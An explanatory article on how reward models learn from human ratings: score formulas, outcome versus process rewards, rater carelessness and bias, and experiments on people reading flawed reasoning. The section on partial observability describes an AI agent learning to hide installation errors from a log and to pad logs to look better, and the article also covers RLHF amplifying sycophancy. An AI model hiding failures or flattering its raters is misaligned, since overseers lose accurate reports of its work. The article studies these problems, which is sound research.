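# Whether reward models trained on human ratings reward written reasoning or only final answers

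## What raters judge and what a reward model learns from it

A reward model is a program that scores a language model's output. Developers train it on judgments of earlier outputs, made by paid raters or sometimes by other programs, and then use its scores to train the language model. Many outputs now include written reasoning steps followed by a final answer. The score for such an output could depend on whether the steps are correct, whether the answer is correct, or something more superficial, such as length.

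A response's final answer and its written reasoning (the steps set out before the answer) can deserve different marks. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) print an example that they picked for being bad. The problem comes from GSM8K, a collection of arithmetic word problems. Tyrion changes his face mask twice on every outing and goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use in two days? A language model calculated 3 × 2 = 6 and 6 × 2 = 12, which is the correct answer, but its written reasoning was partly nonsense. It wrote that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that there are two days in a day.

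### From a rating to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. A language model produced several responses to the same prompt, and a rater, one of about 40 contractors, ranked between four and nine of them. A reward model learned to predict those rankings. Then a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model, called the policy in this role, so that its responses scored higher, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. This last stage used the reward model's scores instead of labels from raters.

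Raters disagree a good deal. Any two of the contractors who labelled the training data agreed about 73% of the time, so a reward model has to learn probabilities rather than one fixed order. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Suppose a clean solution to the mask problem scores 2.0 and the garbled one scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) = 1 / (1 + 0.223) ≈ 0.82, so the predicted chance that a rater picks the clean solution is 82%. Training then applies a penalty that depends on the rater's actual choice. The penalty is −ln 0.82, or about 0.20, if the rater picked the clean solution, and −ln 0.18, or about 1.70, if the rater picked the garbled one. Training adjusts the scores to keep the average penalty low over many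 thousands of pairs.

A reward model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes none of them, as Lambert notes in the textbook chapter *Reward Modeling*. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an earlier paper on learning rewards from people's choices between short video clips, compares the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of who will win. The formula has no separate term for reasoning. Each response gets one score, and the rater's choice does not record the reason for it.

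### Three kinds of label

Training on raters' choices between whole responses produces a preference reward model, the kind just described. Developers who want more specific feedback can label the final answer or the individual steps.

For the mask problem, an answer label is 1 if the solution ends in 12 and 0 if it doesn't. A program can usually assign this label. An outcome reward model learns to predict it from the full text of the solution, and in the common set-up, training copies that label onto every token (a word or fragment of a word). The remark about two days in a day therefore gets a 1. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that automatic grading gives the wrong label to solutions that reach the right answer by incorrect reasoning. The steps are still part of the model's input, though, and bad steps may help it predict wrong answers.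 Uesato and colleagues tested whether that happens on school arithmetic.

Step labels record whether each step of a solution is correct. A process reward model trained on them estimates the probability that each step is correct, and Lightman and colleagues multiply these probabilities to score the whole solution. If three steps have probabilities of 0.95, 0.2 and 0.9, the score is about 0.17, so one step that is probably wrong gives the solution a low score even if the final answer is correct.

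A reward model's type doesn't determine whether its labels reflect the written reasoning or only the final answer. Lambert notes that some developers pair a right solution with a wrong one and train on the pair with the Bradley-Terry formula. This produces a preference reward model, but its labels concern only answers. Other developers use no reward model. Lambert's *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling* describes a set-up in which a short piece of code extracts the final answer, compares it with the correct one and returns 1 or 0, regardless of the model's reasoning.

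The contrast between supervising process and supervising outcomes became a topic of its own in April 2022, when Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought, which was building the research assistant Elicit, published *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. They argued that people should train AI systems on steps that people understand and can check. Their first reason was that many important tasks, such as forecasting a policy's effects over decades, yield no outcome in time to train on. Their second was that where an outcome measure does exist, a capable enough system will eventually find ways to raise it without doing what its designers wanted. They credited most of these ideas to Paul Christiano and Jonathan Uesato, and conceded the serious difficulty that training directly for the result can almost always do better on any single metric. Uesato and colleagues took up the framing that November and, to their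 knowledge, were the first to test it by experiment.

### Right answers and sound reasoning

Here, reasoning is sound when its steps are correct and support the final answer. Reasoning can be sound or unsound, and the answer right or wrong, which gives four combinations. The table's names for them come from *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), and its solutions to the mask problem are made up.

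| | Sound reasoning | Flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Near ideal: 3 outings × 2 masks = 6 a day; 6 × 2 days = 12. Answer: 12 | Lucky guess: 4 outings in two days, 3 masks on each; 4 × 3 = 12. Answer: 12 |
| Wrong answer | Near-miss: 3 outings × 2 masks = 6 a day; 6 × 2 days = 12. Answer: 21 | Fully bad: 3 outings + 2 masks = 5 a day; 5 × 2 days = 10. Answer: 10 |

The near-miss category fits the definition a little loosely, since sound steps can't support a wrong answer. In practice, the label covers solutions that are correct until an error at the very end.

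Lucky guesses matter most because checking only the final answer doesn't catch them. Uesato and colleagues measure them with the trace error rate, the share of correct-answer solutions that contain at least one wrong step. How high this rate is remains disputed. For *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) had mathematics graduate students with competition experience check solutions by two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, to 146 competition problems. The models got 117 answers right (80.1%), but only 49.6% of those rested on sound reasoning. On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the models got 13 answers right, and the students judged the reasoning unsound in all 13.

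*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), by contrast, reports that mismatches between the correctness of the answer and the validity of the reasoning were extremely rare for every model tested on MATH-500, an easier set of 500 problems. The paper attributes this to the large number of possible answers to a mathematics problem, which makes bad reasoning unlikely to reach the right one.

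Both findings could be true. Olympiad problems encourage a shortcut that easier ones don't need: trying a few cases, spotting the pattern and stating it without proof. Guo and colleagues count that as an error even when the pattern holds. They also used human checkers, while the MATH-500 result relies on another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Guo and colleagues found that language models used as judges often miss flawed reasoning. It seems safest to assume that the trace error rate depends on the problems and the standard of checking as much as on the model that wrote the solutions.

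### Comparisons that can answer the question

A reward model would score the near-ideal solution above the fully bad one whether it rewarded reasoning or only final answers, so we can't tell from this comparison which it rewards. Where bad reasoning usually leads to a wrong answer, most pairs with one right and one wrong answer will have the same problem, because the solution with the right answer will also have the better reasoning.

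Two responses with the same answer but different reasoning are far more useful for showing whether a reward model scores reasoning. If the score depended only on the answer, the near-ideal solution and the lucky guess would score the same, and the Bradley-Terry formula would give each a σ(0) = 0.5 probability of being preferred. Any consistent gap between their scores must come from the text before the answer. The same holds for two wrong answers. *CAPO* (2025) describes such a pair, in which one solution has the right idea but an off-by-one error at the end and the other is misconceived from its first line. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one would give both solutions 0. Comparing a lucky guess with a near-miss is also informative, because a model that scores answers and one that scores reasoning would rank them in opposite orders.

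Wang and colleagues tested all four combinations of good or bad reasoning with right or wrong answers. They generated solutions to mathematics and programming problems with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, checked the answers by machine, and had human annotators, with some automatic help, judge the steps. Right answers reached through bad reasoning earned rewards comparable to those of good solutions, and good reasoning that ended in a wrong answer earned about as little as fully bad solutions. This is true by definition for a reward that checks only the answer. More surprisingly, they report the same pattern for two process reward models, which are designed to score steps. The experiment calls for some caution because it serves to motivate their own training method, but it gives reason not to take a reward model's type as proof of what it rewards.

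If two responses give the same answer but get different scores, the reasoning affects the score, though not necessarily in a desirable way. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) added cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours option B, and collected cases in which the cue made a model switch its answer. They then paired responses that gave the same answer, one disclosing the cue's influence and one omitting it. Because they had no access to the developers' real reward models, they prompted GPT-4o to rate each response from 0 to 10 for how well it followed instructions. Excluding draws, the response that omitted the influence won between 63% and 71% of the time, depending on the model that wrote it, so disclosing the influence lowered scores. The study didn't use human ratings directly, and disclosing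 a cue's influence is different from reasoning soundly, but comparing responses with the same answer is the right way to test whether reasoning affects the score.

Even a well-matched pair of responses can be misleading if the one with sound reasoning is also longer or sounds more confident. The cleanest tests change one step and keep everything else the same.

### Four questions that are easy to confuse

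The process from rating to policy raises four separate questions: whether the rater read the reasoning, whether the label reflects it, whether the reward model responds to it, and whether the policy learns it. People often cite evidence about one of these questions as if it answered all four.

Some responses contain no written reasoning for a rater to judge. More than half of the InstructGPT prompts asked for a piece of writing or for ideas, and a good response to those may contain no worked steps. Other responses include reasoning that the rater doesn't see. Many current models write their reasoning between special tags before the reply, and a developer can leave that part out of the rating, much as DeepSeek scored only the visible summary for helpfulness when it trained R1. The hidden reasoning then affects the rating only through the reply it leads to.

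Even when raters read the reasoning, their labels may not reflect it. A rater may notice the error about two days in a day and still choose that response because its answer, 12, is right and the instructions were to pick the more helpful response. Asking for step labels reduces this problem but doesn't remove it because, as Uesato and colleagues observe, a person evaluating a step may be judging the step itself or relying on the final outcome. Conversely, where sound steps and right answers nearly always occur together, labels will match the quality of the reasoning even if nobody read it.

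A reward model's accuracy doesn't show which features of a response it rewards. The InstructGPT reward models predicted the choices of raters outside their training group 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for raters within it. This is good evidence that the models had learned a preference the raters shared, but that preference could have been for careful reasoning or for tidy formatting.

Much of the research does not test how reward models affect the policy. Lightman and colleagues chose not to train a policy with their reward models. They used best-of-N, sampling N solutions and keeping the one with the highest score, and then checked only the final answer, so a lucky guess counted as a success. Chua and Evans suspect that training with reward models that score the whole output, including the reasoning, led older chatbots to leave real influences on their answers out of their explanations.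 However, their experiment only scores finished responses, and they call it indirect evidence. Uesato and colleagues caution that even when a policy learns to write sound steps, the text need not represent the reasoning inside the network.

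## How careless ratings differ from biased ratings

A rater who skips the written reasoning still has to choose a response, and what a reward model learns depends on how the rater chooses. The rater may be generally careless and pick at random, or selectively inattentive and judge the final answer without checking the steps. The rater may also use a surface feature, such as length or a confident tone, as a substitute for checking.

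### A worked example

Suppose careful raters compare pairs of solutions. When both solutions give the same answer but only one has sound reasoning, the raters choose that one 90% of the time. When the reasoning is equally good but only one answer is right, they choose the solution with the right answer 95% of the time. A Bradley-Terry reward model fits these choices when the gap between the two solutions' scores equals the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is how often raters choose the better solution. That gap is 2.20 for sound reasoning and 2.94 for a right answer.

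If only 30% of raters are careful and the rest choose at random in every comparison, sound reasoning wins 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.7 × 0.50 = 62% of the time, and a right answer wins 63.5% of the time. The gaps shrink to 0.49 for sound reasoning and 0.55 for a right answer, but the gap for a right answer is still larger.

If the other 70% check only answers, they pick the right answer as reliably as careful raters do, so the gap between right and wrong answers stays at 2.94. They choose at random between two solutions with the same answer, and sound reasoning again wins 62% of the time. A right answer now carries six times the weight of sound reasoning in the labels, compared with 1.3 times for careful raters.

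Finally, suppose these 70% also favor a confident tone when the answers match, and the flawed solution sounds more confident, so they choose it 70% of the time. Sound reasoning then wins 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.7 × 0.30 = 48% of comparisons, so the flawed solution now gets the higher score.

| Raters | Sound reasoning wins | Score gap | Right answer wins | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All careful | 90% | 2.20 | 95% | 2.94 |
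| 30% careful, 70% choose at random | 62% | 0.49 | 63.5% | 0.55 |
| 30% careful, 70% check only answers | 62% | 0.49 | 95% | 2.94 |
| 30% careful, 70% check answers and follow tone | 48% | −0.08 | 95% | 2.94 |

If a share p of raters read the reasoning and choose the sound solution 90% of the time, while the rest choose it 30% of the time, sound reasoning wins more than half the comparisons when 0.9p + 0.3(1 − p) > 0.5. This simplifies to p > 1/3, so more than a third of raters must read the reasoning. The threshold rises as inattentive raters favor the confident solution more strongly. If they chose it 90% of the time, more than half of all raters would have to read the reasoning. If they chose at random, any share above zero would be enough.

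The example assumes that the flawed solution is the confident one. If sound and flawed solutions were confident equally often, the effects would cancel on average, and raters would prefer the sound solution in 62% of comparisons overall. The reward model could still learn to reward confidence itself, and a policy trained on its scores could then learn to write flawed solutions confidently.

### What more data can cure

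Collecting more comparisons can mostly make up for general carelessness, though it is expensive. A 62% preference is 12 percentage points above chance, compared with 40 for careful raters. Random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so detecting the weaker preference with the same confidence takes about (40/12)² ≈ 11 times as many comparisons.

If raters are selectively inattentive, extra ratings only make the 62% estimate more precise, but if a cue misleads them, extra ratings make the problem worse. A result of 48% is hard to tell from 50% with 100 ratings, but with 10,000 it is four standard errors below 50%, and the reward model reliably learns a preference in the wrong direction. Both faults lead to reward misspecification, where the reward systematically favours something other than what its designers want.

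The effect of a bias depends on whether raters share it. *BA-DPO* (2026) contains a proof that splits each rater's bias into a part common to all raters and a personal deviation. The common part depends only on the prompt and the response, so a reward can represent it just as it represents real quality. No policy can represent the deviations, because they depend on who gave the rating, which the policy never observes. Even a small shared bias can affect the reward. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) works through an example in which the probability that raters prefer one response shifts from 0.50 to 0.53. A reward model that fitted this shift exactly would put a gap of about 0.12 between the rewards for two responses that raters would otherwise like equally.

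In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), one systematic error, a uniform shift of the rating scale, barely changed a reward model's accuracy. Accuracy fell as more of the training labels were made random. On RewardBench, a standard set of test comparisons, the model scored 80.4% with a quarter of its labels random, 75.7% with half and 72.2% with three quarters. With entirely random labels it scored 53.2%, close to chance.

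Accuracy can stay almost the same even when label errors weaken a reward model's preferences, though. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped the preferred and rejected responses in a random share of pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of about 160,000 comparisons of chatbot replies, and then trained reward models on the altered data. Swapping 35% of labels would be equivalent to having 70% of raters choose at random. Swapping 10% lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. But the average score gap between preferred and rejected responses halved at a swap rate of about 16% for a small model and 33% for a larger one.

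Wu also found that random errors didn't weaken every signal equally, whereas in the worked example they nearly do. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% of the labels swapped. Careless ratings can apparently make a reward model more dependent on surface features even if no rater relied on those features.

Errors on close calls do the most harm. When Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the small model reversed 40% of its preferences, compared with 23% for the 30% with the largest gaps. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which tests ways of correcting wrong labels in simulations, concludes that no method can undo flips on close calls. Two solutions with the same answer and one differing step may well be close calls for many raters, so these errors may especially limit what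 a reward model learns about reasoning.

### What hard training does to a small bias

Training a policy to score highly on a reward model magnifies what the reward model has learned. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of this training that multiplies each response's original probability by e^(βr) and rescales the results to sum to 1. The term r is the response's score, and β measures how strongly training favours higher scores.

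Suppose a policy starts out writing sound and flawed solutions equally often. With the gap of −0.08 from the worked example, 48% of its solutions are sound after training at a β of 1, 31% at a β of 10, and about 2% at a β of 50. With the gap of +0.49 that random raters produce, 99% are sound at a β of 10. Given enough data, harder training therefore compensates for general carelessness, but it also amplifies a barely visible bias until nearly all solutions are flawed.

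Shapira and colleagues apply the analysis to sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief. They show that, with unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can fit them, gentle training increases sycophancy exactly when the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing response to the correcting one is positive. Because the average is over log-odds, a few strong preferences can outweigh many mild ones.

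To test the prediction, the researchers generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. On those prompts, best-of-N sampling selected sycophantic responses more often as N grew, and on the rest it selected them less often. Because the experiment used reward models that were already trained, it is stronger evidence that scores affect behaviour than that raters' judgments produced those scores.

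Random errors cause a different problem at this stage. Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, had each corrupted reward model choose among them, and graded the choices with a reward model trained on the original labels. When half the labels were swapped, which leaves no information in them, the chosen responses were no better than random ones. Yet the corrupted model's own scores kept rising with N, the number of responses it chose from. This is a form of reward over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising after real quality stops improving. The grader was trained on HH-RLHF, so this test would not reveal any bias the original raters shared.

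*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) warned that models "are incentivized to exploit idiosyncracies of the labeling process", and that it is therefore risky to evaluate a model with the same group of raters who trained it. Correcting for one cue may not be enough. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that when a reward model relies on several correlated surface features, removing the reward for one can push the policy towards another.

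### How often raters agree

Two raters choosing at random between two responses would agree half the time. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), raters agreed with each other on 72% of the training comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues found a similar rate among the raters who produced InstructGPT's training data, and 77% among a separate group who produced none. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which introduced HH-RLHF, reports about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. Anthropic had not filtered the crowdworkers on agreement.

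Carelessness doesn't explain all of the raters' disagreement with the researchers, because in the summarisation project the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time on one set of comparisons. Their agreement ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to 80% on the easiest, and reached 95% where they had discussed the cases. Taking the majority choice of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, which would be expected if part of the error was random. Leaving out the raters with the lowest agreement did not improve the reward model.

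For other datasets, researchers report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. These figures depend heavily on filtering. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), a dataset of rated responses, kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after its makers kept only the three closest ratings and added further checks. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.890 for the successor dataset, also after dropping outlying ratings, along with samples on which even the closest three differed widely. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports 0.389 for HelpSteer2 with the excluded samples and ratings restored, and 0.268 for MultiPref, another preference dataset.

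Even high agreement in unfiltered data wouldn't show that raters had read the reasoning. In the worked example with selective inattention, two raters picked at random would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of pairs with one right and one wrong answer, but on only 0.62² + 0.38² = 52.9% of pairs with the same answer. A dataset made up mostly of the first kind of pair would therefore have high agreement even though 70% of its raters never checked a step.

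Raters also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of chatbot responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. Ten people is a small group, and a later verdict of "about the same" did not count as agreement, but the accuracy with which any reward model can predict ratings is clearly limited to well below 100%.

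*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for such reversals in existing data. In PRISM, a dataset of scored chatbot replies, some people rated two near-identical items. In 19.9% of these pairs, the same person's scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One rater scored the same reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100.

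Their results also suggest that errors from inconsistent raters aren't always random. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, the less consistent half of raters scored prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks, so Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that inattention explains all of it. Whatever the cause, it seems unwise to assume that unreliable raters' errors cancel out.

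### Carelessness and taste

Raters may also disagree because they want different things. Zhang and colleagues examined pairs on which raters had chosen opposite responses, and attributed over 75% of the disagreements to factors such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt. Errors in the responses contributed to 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases. The categories overlap and rest on the researchers' own reading of a sample, but the result is evidence against treating every minority vote as a mistake. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 38.97% of HH-RLHF labels are noisy, but some of those labels could reflect differences in taste.

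The wording of the question also affects how often raters agree. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference, 69.00% when they judged helpfulness separately, and 66.53% when they judged safety separately. Some of the disagreement over the overall preference probably came from raters weighing helpfulness and safety differently.

How much a mistake in written reasoning matters can be a matter of taste, even though whether a step is correct is not. A rater may knowingly prefer a clear solution with a slip to a flawless but tedious one. A rater with this preference should choose fairly consistently when rating the same pair again, whereas one choosing at random won't.

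### Raters who see only part of what happened

Even an attentive rater can reward the wrong thing if some of the evidence is missing. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a rater who sees an incomplete record, forms a belief about what happened, and rates the value expected under that belief. Ordinary training treats the rating as if it were based on what actually happened.

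In one of their examples, an AI agent installs software while the rater reads a log. The agent can redirect error messages away from the log. If the rater isn't suspicious enough of a clean log, a failed installation with hidden errors earns a better rating than one with visible errors, and the agent learns to hide them. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the policy looks better to the rater partly because the rater overestimates it more. In another example, a successful installation leaves no message, and a rater who is too suspicious assumes that the agent skipped it. The agent then learns to produce long logs that the rater would rather not have. This is overjustification, where a policy gives up real value to stop the rater underestimating it.

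The main theorem covers cases where what happened fully determines what the rater sees. In these cases, a policy that is best by the learned reward, but not truly best, must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to a truly best policy that is not best by the learned reward.

A rater who looks only at final answers similarly cannot tell a sound derivation from a lucky guess. Suppose the rater believes that 80% of right answers come from sound reasoning, and values sound reasoning at 1 and a lucky guess at 0. Every right answer then has an expected value of 0.8. A rater with the same belief who valued sound reasoning at 0 and a lucky guess at 4 would also arrive at 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 and make the same choices, so we could not determine from any number of ratings which of these opposite sets of values a rater held.

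Lang and colleagues prove more generally that, even with unlimited comparisons and an exact model of the rater's beliefs, the data determine the true values only up to a constant and any change that averages to zero under those beliefs. When no such change is possible, as is sometimes the case, only the constant remains unknown. In four small simulations, training that accounted for the rater's partial view found the best policy in three, while ordinary training found it in none.

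Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose modelling which features a rater believes are present, because writing down the rater's beliefs about every possible sequence of events would be impractical. They describe an experiment in which raters thought a simulated robot hand was grasping a ball when it was only in front of it. Developers who knew this could attribute the raters' approval to grasping rather than to the hand's actual position. The framework also covers a rater who sees a whole proof but lacks the skill to tell whether it is correct. It is still theoretical and requires knowing a good deal about what raters believe.

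### Tests that tell the faults apart

The simplest check for general carelessness is to have people rate the same pair twice. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked people to rate how similar two responses were. It repeated some pairs after a long delay with the order reversed, and included pairs of identical responses to catch careless raters. Reversing the order exposes raters who always favour one side of the screen. But a rater who consistently prefers a confident tone would pass, and one who checks only final answers would fail only on pairs where the answers match.

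Testers can check more directly whether raters read the reasoning by planting some errors in the steps and others in the final answer. A generally careless rater misses both kinds, while a rater who is inattentive only to the reasoning misses just the errors in the steps. Planting the same error in a confident and a hesitant version of a response shows whether tone affects how often raters catch it.

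Reading time is weaker evidence. A rater who takes ten seconds to choose between two 400-word solutions can't have read both, but a slow rater may have been distracted or reading without checking. Wu gives another reason for caution with an experiment on 50 people, in which the website sometimes displayed the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen and asked them to justify it. Participants missed 91% of these swaps, and the justifications they wrote were indistinguishable from genuine ones in length and timing.

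The most informative test uses pairs matched on answer, length and tone, then varies one feature at a time. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) applies this method to trained preference models, isolating surface features one by one, and finds that the models conflict with the majority of human raters in 39.4% of cases. The same design works on raters. With 30% careful raters, as in the worked example, it would produce these results:

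| Pair | Others choose at random | Others check only answers | Others check answers and follow tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal reasoning, one right answer: right answer wins | 63.5% | 95% | 95% |
| Same answer, sound solution more confident: sound wins | 62% | 62% | 76% |
| Same answer, tone matched: sound wins | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Same answer, flawed solution more confident: sound wins | 62% | 62% | 48% |

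The row with matched tone measures how much the labels reflect reasoning, but it is the same for all three groups. A tester needs the first row to detect selective inattention and the two rows with unequal tone to detect the substitute cue.

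## People reading deliberately flawed reasoning

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted errors in AI explanations of moral judgments and had 800 crowdworkers in the United States read one explanation each. The researchers didn't train a reward model on the responses, so the experiment tests only what people notice and how they rate it.

### Omissions, contradictions and inventions

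Each participant saw a picture, a short description of a situation, a step-by-step explanation and a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally wrong. The 400 situations came from MORALISE, a collection of situations that human annotators have labelled acceptable or unacceptable. For each situation, one participant saw the "right" verdict, meaning the one that matched the label, and another saw the opposite verdict.

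The language model GPT-4V wrote the explanations. The researchers left some clean and put one flaw into each of the others. For an omission, they removed a sentence that the verdict depended on. For a contradiction, they reversed a claim so that it clashed with the rest. For an invention, which the paper calls a hallucination, they added a plausible detail that was in neither the picture nor the description. Suppose the explanation is that a man is taking an umbrella from a stand and it belongs to someone else, so taking it is wrong. An omission would drop the point about ownership, a contradiction would change a later step so that the umbrella is his own, and an invention would add a shouting owner who isn't in the picture.

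Participants then answered three questions in a fixed order: whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
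| Invention | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Since 15.5% of participants reported an error in clean reasoning, some of the reports about flawed reasoning were probably false alarms. Omissions raised the rate of reported errors by 24 percentage points, compared with 54 for contradictions and 51 for inventions.

Omissions are hard to catch because the reader has to notice something that isn't there. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have thought the missing step too obvious to mention, in which case accepting the explanation isn't clearly a mistake. The result is still worrying, because omissions were also the most common flaw in unaltered explanations from six current models.

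### How much depends on the verdict

Participants who agreed with the verdict also tended to trust the system (correlation 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match). Participants were less likely to report an error if they agreed with the verdict (−0.29) or trusted the system (−0.45). When they missed a planted error, their agreement averaged 4.08 and their trust 3.12, almost as high as for clean reasoning. When they reported an error, the averages were 3.30 and 1.99.

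These correlations could arise because spotting an error made people reject the verdict, or because disliking the verdict sent them looking for errors. Park and colleagues say they have not shown that agreement causes inattention. However, they assigned the verdicts themselves, so a breakdown in the paper's appendix gives a better idea of how a verdict affects readers.

| Reasoning | Right verdict: reported an error | Agreement | Trust | Wrong verdict: reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
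|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4% | 5.86 | 4.45 | 27% | 2.54 | 1.97 |
| Omission | 31% | 5.15 | 3.72 | 48% | 2.81 | 1.98 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 4.62 | 3.10 | 82% | 2.45 | 1.55 |
| Invention | 51% | 4.68 | 3.02 | 78% | 2.07 | 1.43 |

With clean reasoning, 27% of participants reported an error when the verdict was wrong and 4% when it was right. This is understandable, because if a conclusion looks false, something that led to it probably is too. But the higher detection rates for wrong verdicts therefore aren't evidence of closer reading. Compared with clean reasoning, contradictions raised error reports by 51 percentage points when the verdict was right and 55 when it was wrong. Inventions raised them by 47 and 51 points, and omissions by 27 and 21. Participants seem to have told flawed reasoning from clean reasoning about equally well in both cases, and the verdict mainly changed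 how ready they were to report an error.

### What a reward model could learn from such scores

When the verdict was right, so that checking the final answer would not catch the flawed reasoning, an omission lowered agreement by 0.71 points and a contradiction lowered it by 1.24. When the verdict was wrong, an omission raised agreement by 0.27, possibly by chance. This increase offset part of the drop, so omissions lowered agreement by only 0.21 points on average across all verdicts, compared with 0.69 for contradictions.

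The verdict still had a much larger effect. When the reasoning was clean, changing the verdict from right to wrong lowered agreement by 3.32 points, nearly five times the effect of an omission. This is to be expected, because people were rating their agreement with the verdict.

The trust question is closer to the overall rating that a reward model usually learns from. A wrong verdict lowered the trust score by 2.48 points. When the verdict was right, a missing step lowered it by 0.73, a contradiction by 1.35 and an invention by 1.43. A reward model that learned to predict these scores would penalise both bad reasoning and wrong verdicts, but it would penalise a wrong verdict more than three times as heavily as a missing step. The readers' scores clearly depended on the reasoning, which is evidence against the simplest version of the worry that people rate only answers.

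Paid raters might not behave the same way. Asking about errors first prompts people to look for them, and someone who has just reported an error may feel obliged to mark the response down. Ratings collected without that question might depend less on the reasoning. But the participants had no training and saw only one explanation each. A rater comparing two responses side by side might notice an omission because the other response includes the missing step. Moral questions also lack settled answers, so participants couldn't check the verdict by working it out themselves, as a rater could with an arithmetic problem.

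The wording of the question may greatly affect how well readers detect flaws. When Park and colleagues asked a language model whether the reasoning contained an error, it caught 31% of omissions. When they gave it definitions of the three flaws, it caught 79%, with the same 20% false alarm rate. Telling it to look for missing premises raised detection to 90% but also raised false alarms to 50%. The researchers didn't test these instructions on people. If people responded similarly, clear definitions would help raters more than a general request to be careful.

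### Confident wording

The researchers also varied the tone of the explanations. Hedged versions used words such as "might" and "perhaps", and confident ones used words such as "definitely" and "without doubt". Participants reported an error in 50.4% of hedged explanations, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. Average agreement and trust hardly changed with tone.

Park and colleagues conclude that confidence suppresses scrutiny, which may be partly right. But the three averages appear to include clean explanations, since the flawed ones alone would average about 58%. Some of the drop could come from readers wrongly flagging fewer clean explanations. Some probably also comes from readers missing more errors, since the effect was largest for omissions.

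The experiment found no change in trust, but it was too small to detect the slight increase that confident wording might cause. Participants who missed an error gave trust scores 1.13 points higher than those who caught one, so if confident wording makes another 6.5% of readers miss an error, average trust should rise by only about 0.07 points. A reward model trained on many thousands of comparisons could still pick up an effect that small.

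### The same answer with sound or flawed reasoning

In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) kept the answer fixed and varied the reasoning. Their 68 participants each considered six factual questions. One was whether Miami is on the American West Coast, and the answer was no in both versions. The sound reasoning was that Miami is in Florida, on the Atlantic. The flawed reasoning was that Miami is in California but lies on the Atlantic, so it isn't on the West Coast.

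Participants accepted the same answer 94% of the time when the reasoning was sound and 86% of the time when it was flawed. Flawed reasoning also lowered their trust in the information from 4.09 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

The effect is modest, but the task left little room for a larger one, because most adults know where Miami is and it is sensible to accept a right answer despite a silly argument for it. If the researchers had shown people both versions and asked which was better, the preference for sound reasoning might have been much stronger.

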